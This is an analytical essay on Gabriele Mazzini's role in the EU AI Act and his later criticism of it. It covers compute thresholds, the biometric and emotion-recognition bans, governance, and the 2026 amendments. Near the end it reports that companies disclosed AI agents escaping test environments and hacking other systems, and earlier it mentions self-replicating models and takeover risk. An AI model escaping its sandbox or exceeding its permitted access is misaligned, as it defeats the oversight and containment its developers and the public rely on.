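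The documents support Mazzini more on the number than on the idea of a threshold. The briefing of 17 October, two weeks before the American executive order, proposed a FLOP threshold for "very capable" models but gave no figure. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a draft dated 28 November, gives the American figure of 10²⁶, along with a test of reach set at 10,000 registered business users. By 6 December the negotiators had cut the threshold to 10²⁵. The drafts give no reason for the change, but at the higher figure the upper tier might well have been empty when the law took effect. The model with 400 billion parameters would have fallen below the 10²⁶ threshold. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, but the EU kept its threshold.

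The amount of compute used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. With better methods or data, a model below the threshold can match an older one above it. The October briefing acknowledged that the measure rested on very recent research that covered only language models. The Act therefore treats the threshold as a presumption. A provider whose model reaches it must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission then decides whether to accept that argument.

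The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier even if it falls below the threshold. Under the final rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51*, it may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. And it can change the threshold through a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block. Mazzini considered this power crucial because a model that had counted as large two years earlier no longer did.

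### Extinction risk and the "regulatory moat"

In early 2024, the Ralph Bunche Institute asked Mazzini whether AI might wipe out humanity, and he was "very skeptical". He and his colleagues had written the law for concrete risks, such as a medical device that fails or a program that discriminates between job applicants. He said they had never considered systems "getting out of control". He thought talk of extinction kept the public from a more grounded conversation about risks and benefits.

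This is accurate for the proposal but not for the Act. In a recital of the 6 December draft, the negotiators drew attention to risks including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. The recital stayed in the final law. Mazzini conceded that the subject had entered the debate with foundation models.

Mazzini thought the scientists who called for a pause deserved attention, although other scientists disagreed with them. He was more suspicious of industry leaders who called their own technology extremely dangerous and asked for tight controls, such as a licence for each model before release. He feared that some companies wanted a "regulatory moat", meaning rules so expensive to follow that new competitors could not enter the market.

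The suspicion is plausible, since a licence costs a start-up far more, relative to its size, than it costs a giant. But the chapter that came out of the negotiations does little to shield large companies from competition. It requires no licence, and its heaviest duties fall on companies that can afford the largest training runs. The motives of some companies also do not settle whether the danger is real, because people with no product to protect believe in it too. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. He has warned that AI systems more intelligent than people could escape human control. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the method of training AI on human feedback, also considers an AI takeover a serious risk.

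Researchers still disagree about this, and Mazzini was speaking about much weaker systems than those of 2026. His doubts about extinction are also a weak argument against the upper tier, because it also covers cyberattacks, help with making weapons and failures of critical infrastructure. A regulator could reject the extinction scenario and still want developers to test for those other risks.

### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

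Mazzini's most specific objections are to two bans that Parliament introduced. One forbids AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education. He told Spence that this ban was too rigid, because such systems could help keep students engaged, adapt lessons to them or support their mental health. The GDPR already regulated profiling, and he would have preferred safeguards to a ban.

The ban is narrower than the one Parliament had asked for, which also covered police and border authorities. The October briefing set out two compromises, and the legislators chose the one that limited the ban to workplaces and education and classed other uses as high-risk. They made exceptions for medical and safety reasons, which Mazzini mentions. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* stresses that these are the only two exceptions.

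Of his three examples, mental health support is therefore allowed if it is genuinely medical. Adapting lessons is mostly allowed too, because the Act defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A tutoring program may use a pupil's wrong answers to detect that she is struggling, but it may not use a webcam to detect whether she is frustrated. The ban mainly affects his example of student engagement, at least where the software relies on cameras.

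The legislators explained in a recital that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person's expressions vary, so emotion recognition systems are unreliable and may discriminate. Employees and pupils are also in a weak position to refuse. Mazzini accepts that the concerns about accuracy and privacy are valid, but he does not address this imbalance of power. It is the best reason for choosing a ban over safeguards, because a safeguard such as consent means little when an employer asks for it.

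The other ban covers systems that use biometric data to sort people by race, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and a few similar traits. Mazzini asked Spence what would happen if a system had to detect race to correct racial bias. In his view, the rule applies "regardless of context or outcome".

That is too strong. The ban, whose opening Mishcon de Reya reproduces, covers systems that categorise people "individually", and it exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. A company can therefore label test photographs by race and check whether its face recognition makes more mistakes with one group. Article 10 of the Act as adopted in 2024 also lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, provided this is strictly necessary, other data would not do, and they protect the data and delete it afterwards.

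His objection still holds in one situation. A face recognition system at a gate might be less accurate for some groups, and the provider might want it to estimate each visitor's race and adjust its settings accordingly. Such a system would categorise individuals, and the ban has no exception for good intentions. Mazzini could also have pointed out that the ban partly repeats existing law, since the October briefing noted that data protection rules already prohibited most processing of this kind. The legislators kept the ban, with an exception for categorising biometric data in law enforcement.

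## His criticism of the Act and his advice on changing it, 2024 to 2026

In early 2024 Mazzini still worked for the Commission and defended a single law for the whole economy. He told Brave that AI affects too many areas for a law on one sector to deal with, and that common rules would spare developers from meeting different requirements in Germany, France and Italy. He knew that some of the people he had consulted preferred separate rules for each sector. He also hoped that the Act would be useful to countries outside the EU, as "a blueprint that can work for everybody", but less than two years later he wanted the EU to stop it.

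### From doubts to a call to stop

His first public doubts concerned small firms. In the two conversations with Samila, on 21 June and 1 July 2024, he said he was "not sure we managed to find the proper balance" for them. He resigned in July. On 1 August, the day the Act entered into force, a Bloomberg column published a sharper remark from him. Androuët (2024), a French member of the European Parliament, quoted it in *Fears and regrets expressed by Gabriele Mazzini about the Artificial Intelligence Act*: "the regulatory bar may have been placed too high". She added that he feared legal uncertainty would paralyse European firms to the benefit of American ones, and asked whether the Commission shared his "fears and regrets".

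The Commission set out its general view the following January, in reply to a different question. In *Parliamentary question*, Virkkunen (2025), the executive vice-president responsible for technology, wrote that the Act already limits the burden on companies because few AI systems are high-risk and the providers of many of those can assess their own compliance. This is true of the law's structure, but it does not answer Mazzini's worry about uncertainty, because a company first has to work out whether its system is high-risk. Ten months later, the Commission proposed making the Act less burdensome.

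Mazzini's criticism became broader after he left. In November 2024 he told Aurora Live that about 70 items still needed clarifying, "which is not ideal". In March 2025 he told Spence that the Act was "perhaps too broad", and in the second part of that interview, on 1 April, he recommended starting sector by sector. He still believed in regulating AI. But in an interview published by the Neue Zürcher Zeitung on 12 September, he said of the Act that the EU should "stop it and undo what already applies", or else change it substantially, according to Silicon Continent's translation. He also doubted "whether AI technology should be regulated at all".

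That last remark is only a partial reversal. Mazzini had always wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, but he no longer supported doing so through a single law. He told the newspaper that it would have been better to "close specific legal gaps", which is close to the sectoral approach he had once argued against.

His job may explain some of the change, since an official can hardly attack a law that his institution is trying to get adopted. But he had left the Commission by July 2024, and his criticism kept getting harsher for another year. During that year, the Commission began to publish its guidance and the political mood shifted against heavy regulation. His slides from August 2025 quote Commission President von der Leyen promising to cut red tape, US Vice-President JD Vance warning that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and Mario Draghi, the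 former head of the European Central Bank, urging Europe to learn to benefit from AI. Mazzini does not appear to have commented publicly on the amendments that followed in 2026.

### The complexity of the Act

In those slides, Mazzini supports his complaint by citing the Act's 144 pages and counting more than 70 follow-up tasks for the Commission or under its supervision. The member states have further work of their own. The tasks include nine sets of guidelines and five templates. The Act also gives the Commission 12 powers to adopt delegated acts, which can amend or supplement less essential parts of the law, and 12 to adopt implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for applying it.

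By August 2025 the Commission had published guidelines on the bans (135 pages), on the definition of AI (13) and on general-purpose models (35), as well as a template for summarising training data (13). The code of practice for general-purpose models added more than 50 pages. Together these explanatory documents came to at least 246 pages, which was already longer than the law, and the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on high-risk systems.

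Page counts are a crude measure, though. A start-up may be better off with 135 pages of guidance on the bans than with the bans alone. The Commission may never use some of its 24 powers. Mazzini approves of such powers when they keep the law up to date, as the power to change the compute threshold does. He complained to Aurora Live that the legislators had deleted a power to update the definition of AI.

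His point about timing is better. Companies had to prepare for duties whose details did not yet exist, and he feared that they would spend on compliance the money they needed for research and engineers. In 2024 he advised them to suggest reasonable interpretations to the regulators while so much was still undecided, through industry associations if necessary. That is sensible advice for a company, but it also shows a problem with unclear laws, because the firms with the most lawyers have the best chance of influencing how regulators interpret them.

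He also objects to the overlap with other EU laws. He says on his slides that the proposal had a "relatively clean relationship" with them, but since 2019 the EU has also adopted or revised laws on online platforms, product liability, machinery, consumer credit and platform work. Silicon Continent gives the example of a program that evaluates pupils and adapts lessons to them, which is high-risk under the AI Act. The GDPR separately restricts how much data the program can collect, and on Silicon Continent's reading a person would have to review its automated decisions about a child.

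An American entrepreneur who makes such a program told Silicon Continent's author that he would avoid Europe because the program would soon be illegal there. It is legal if it meets the Act's requirements and does not infer pupils' emotions from their faces or voices. His mistake is some evidence for Mazzini's complaint about clarity, although the entrepreneur may have been listening to the Act's critics.

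### Who enforces the Act

Mazzini's slides describe the final Act's governance as more complex at both EU and national level. The main bodies are these:

| Body | Members | Main task | In the 2021 proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Commission staff | Supervises providers of general-purpose models | No |
| AI Board | One representative of each member state | Coordinates national authorities and advises the Commission | Yes, with the Commission in the chair |
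| Scientific panel | Independent experts | Advises the AI Office and alerts it to systemic risks | No |
| Advisory forum | Industry, civil society and academia | Gives the Board and the Commission outside advice | No |
| Market surveillance authorities | At least one in each member state | Check AI systems on the market | Yes |
| Notifying authorities | At least one in each member state | Approve and monitor the outside bodies that carry out conformity assessments | Yes |

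The legislators added three bodies at EU level, two of which only advise. Much of the criticism concerns the national authorities, which do most of the checking and were already in Mazzini's proposal. Silicon Continent doubts that each country can find staff with the "in-depth understanding" of AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights that the Act requires, when the EU's own AI offices already struggle to recruit.

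The national authorities also differ a great deal. In *The Paradoxes of the European Union’s AI Regulation*, published in The Regulatory Review, administrative law professor Nicoletta Rangone writes that Italy, Spain and Ireland chose authorities under government influence, a choice for which the Commission criticised Italy. Lithuania, Latvia, Slovenia, Cyprus and Luxembourg chose independent regulators, but some of these specialise in telecommunications and others in data or consumer protection. Rangone expects the authorities to interpret the same provisions differently, as happened with the GDPR.

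Mazzini saw this risk in 2024. He told Samila that some authorities might be more rigid than others, but thought that regular meetings would make their practice more consistent and that the Commission could settle conflicts. That may work for open disputes between countries, but it does less about an authority that seldom checks anything, since there may be no decision to challenge.

### Essential details in a voluntary code

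Mazzini calls the rules for general-purpose models vague and complains that they leave "essential details" to the code of practice. The Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but does not specify which tests to run or how much risk may remain. The code fills in much of this, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies do not have to sign the code, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

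He had already given the constitutional reason for his objection when he told Samila that the legislature must decide the essential elements of an EU law, even though the executive can act faster. In March 2025 several lawmakers who had worked on the Act wrote to Virkkunen about the third draft of the code. According to Fortune (2025), they objected that it presented binding duties as "entirely voluntary", including tests of whether a model could enable large-scale discrimination or spread disinformation. They wanted stricter rules than Mazzini does, but they had run into the problem he described, because a disagreement about what the law required had moved to a process in which Parliament had no vote.

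His own proposal also left much of the detail to the bodies that write harmonised standards, so the difference is one of degree. The proposal listed what a high-risk system needed, whereas for systemic risk the legislators wrote down little more than the aim.

### What he would do differently

Mazzini told Spence that if he were advising on AI policy today, he would begin with a few clear high-risk uses and build up the governance system in steps, "testing ideas and refining approaches" along the way. This criticism applies as much to his proposal as to the final Act, because the proposal already covered high-risk uses in eight areas, from education to border control, and created authorities in every member state at once. His slides list "limited scope in use cases" among his original objectives, so either he lost that argument inside the Commission or he now has a stricter idea of what is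 limited.

If the EU regulated AI by sector, rules for hiring software could use the vocabulary of employment law, and people who know the field could enforce them. But the EU would need several laws where it now has one, and a company that sells similar software to schools, banks and employers would have to follow them all. This could add to the overlap between laws that Mazzini complains about. He partly concedes this when he says that a sectoral approach would have needed strong coordination between regulators.

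Mazzini is most definite about small firms. The Act gives them priority access to sandboxes, in which a company tests its system under an authority's supervision and avoids fines if it follows the authority's advice. It also reduces their fees for conformity assessment and simplifies some of their documentation. Mazzini wonders whether authorities will have the capacity to run useful sandboxes and whether start-ups will want to spend time in them. He says none of these measures "fundamentally shifts" the burden. He would have exempted companies below a certain turnover from some of the rules until they grew.

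But he also concedes that "small companies can build harmful systems", which is a serious problem for the idea. A start-up with ten employees can sell a hiring tool that ranks a million applicants. Turnover measures what a company can afford but is a poor guide to how many people its software affects. Parliament had deleted the small providers' exemption for credit scoring on similar grounds.

Mazzini answers that a more nuanced law could have been proportionate "without sacrificing safety", but he does not describe one. The idea works best for duties that mainly produce paperwork. A small provider might keep simpler records and register later, but still have to test its system for accuracy and bias. Exempting it from the tests would be much harder to defend, at least for products used to decide who gets a job or a loan.

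### Competitiveness and the Brussels effect

Foreign companies often follow EU standards because they want to sell in its market, and other governments then copy its rules. Scholars call this the Brussels effect. In mid-2024 Mazzini expected this to happen with AI. He told Samila that the EU had a "first-mover advantage", since every company that wanted European customers would have to comply and other governments would look at the EU's law before writing their own. But he also saw a disadvantage for European start-ups, which must comply from their first day while foreign competitors can grow at home and comply later.

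By November he thought it was too early to call the Act a model for the world. Governments from South America to Asia had asked him about it, and he advised them to consider first whether they had the staff and money to enforce such a law. He told EY that Switzerland could wait to see the Act's benefits and drawbacks before deciding. In spring 2025 he noted that Brazil and some US states were following the EU's emphasis on trustworthy AI, while Singapore and Japan preferred experiments and support to binding rules. That August he gave a talk titled "EU AI Act – a model to follow?" and put a question mark after "Brussels effect" on his slides.

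Mazzini's reasoning on competitiveness changed in the same period. He recalls that the risk of companies moving abroad came up only in passing, because the Commission was counting on trust to speed up adoption. He still finds that theory compelling, but now doubts that the Act's duties are proportionate and thinks large companies will cope with them better than small ones.

Europe lags behind in AI. Silicon Continent counts 40 large foundation models from American companies in 2024, 15 from China and three from the EU. Androuët cited AI patents, of which the EU and the UK together obtained 2% between 2010 and 2022, against 61% for China. But these figures cannot show that the Act caused the lag, because the patents all predate it and its duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. At most, companies may have held back because they expected the rules.

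Defenders of the Act therefore look for other causes. La Repubblica's *Se l'Europa insegue Usa e Cina non è colpa dell'AI Act*, from June 2026, argues that the AI Act is not to blame if Europe is chasing the United States and China. Rangone reports the view that Europe has used regulation as a substitute for investment and lacks capital, computing infrastructure, data and talent. In Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook*, from April 2026, the European commissioner Magnus Brunner denied that regulation was "the enemy of innovation". He contrasted one law for 450 million Europeans with the varying laws of the American states, much as Mazzini had in early 2024. Brunner also admitted that Europe could learn from American flexibility.

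Mazzini accepts that other factors matter, so he and the Act's defenders disagree less than the slogans suggest. The Act could be too burdensome without being the main reason Europe is behind, and in that case repealing it would not close the gap.

### Would a pause help?

Four days after the newspaper interview, Draghi told a conference that the Act was a "source of uncertainty" (Nugent, 2025, *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act*). He wanted to suspend the coming rules for high-risk systems until the EU understood their drawbacks better. Several governments had already asked the Commission to "stop the clock" by postponing the duties that did not yet apply.

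Erixon saw two good reasons for a pause: to give standards and guidance time to catch up, and to make Europe look more welcoming to investors. But he thought a year or two was too short to achieve either, and that a pause would not in itself improve the law. He wanted the EU to review all its laws that affect AI, including the GDPR and the Data Act. Thibault Schrepel, a law professor, agreed in The Regulatory Review that "pauses do not solve design flaws". He proposed that the EU collect data on the Act's effects and set thresholds, such as a number of incidents or a level of compliance costs for small companies, beyond which legislators would have to revise the Act.

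These objections apply more to Draghi than to Mazzini, who had asked for the law to be undone or substantially changed. Schrepel's thresholds would even suit Mazzini's wish to build governance in steps. Erixon does address Mazzini directly when he rejects the "implicit charge" that the rules for general-purpose models are the whole problem. That may be a fair reading of the newspaper interview, but in his slides Mazzini also blames the added bans, the longer high-risk list and the heavier duties on deployers. Their real disagreement is over the proposal's basic concepts, which Erixon thinks were faulty from the start.

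### The amendments and the law in December 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws, and presented the part on the AI Act as a way to lighten burdens and strengthen competitiveness. One change under discussion concerned companies' duty to train their staff in AI. A recital in European Parliament (2026), a text of 26 March, describes this duty as a burden "particularly for smaller enterprises" and would have the member states and the Commission encourage training instead.

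Parliament and Council reached a deal on amending the Act in May 2026, and Parliament adopted the amendments in June. DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026), a law firm commentary, describes the deal as the first real political admission that the Act had caused major problems in practice. According to the commentary, the largest changes are to the rules for industrial AI and for products that sectoral laws already cover.

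Under the original timetable in European Commission slides from 2024, most high-risk duties would have applied from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027. BitMAT's *AI Act* reported in July 2026 that the new dates are December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI in products. These are delays of 16 months and a year, respectively.

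Rangone, writing about the Commission's version of the package, thought that changing core rules months before they applied would itself damage legal certainty, especially for companies that had prepared on time. She also saw a danger to rights in the Commission's plan to drop the registration of systems that only do preparatory work, since such a system may select which taxpayers to investigate or make a mistake about an asylum seeker's origin. Another proposal, related to one of Mazzini's worries, would have made it easier to process sensitive data to detect bias. Rangone feared that dominant companies could use it to legitimise datasets that had not complied with the rules.

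She also objected to the procedure, because the Commission used a fast track without a full public consultation or impact assessment. Mazzini had made much the same complaint about the rush to regulate general-purpose models. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), whose author thinks the Act overregulates, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said Brussels had only given itself more time.

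The amendments make some of the changes Mazzini wanted, delaying the high-risk rules and giving sectoral law a larger role for products. But the Commission did not propose shortening the list of high-risk uses or exempting firms below a certain turnover, and the EU has not undone the rules that already applied. Draghi, several governments and many companies had also asked for changes, so the overlap with Mazzini's advice is not evidence that he brought about the amendments.

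The delays also leave in place the rules for general-purpose models, which are now being enforced. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate the models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, according to Reuters (December 2026). Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

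Mazzini and his colleagues had not considered a loss of control over AI when they wrote the proposal, but the first big case under the Act's rules for general-purpose models may concern something close to it. The case may also show whether his complaint about vagueness is justified. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026) noted that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers tests like those in the case.
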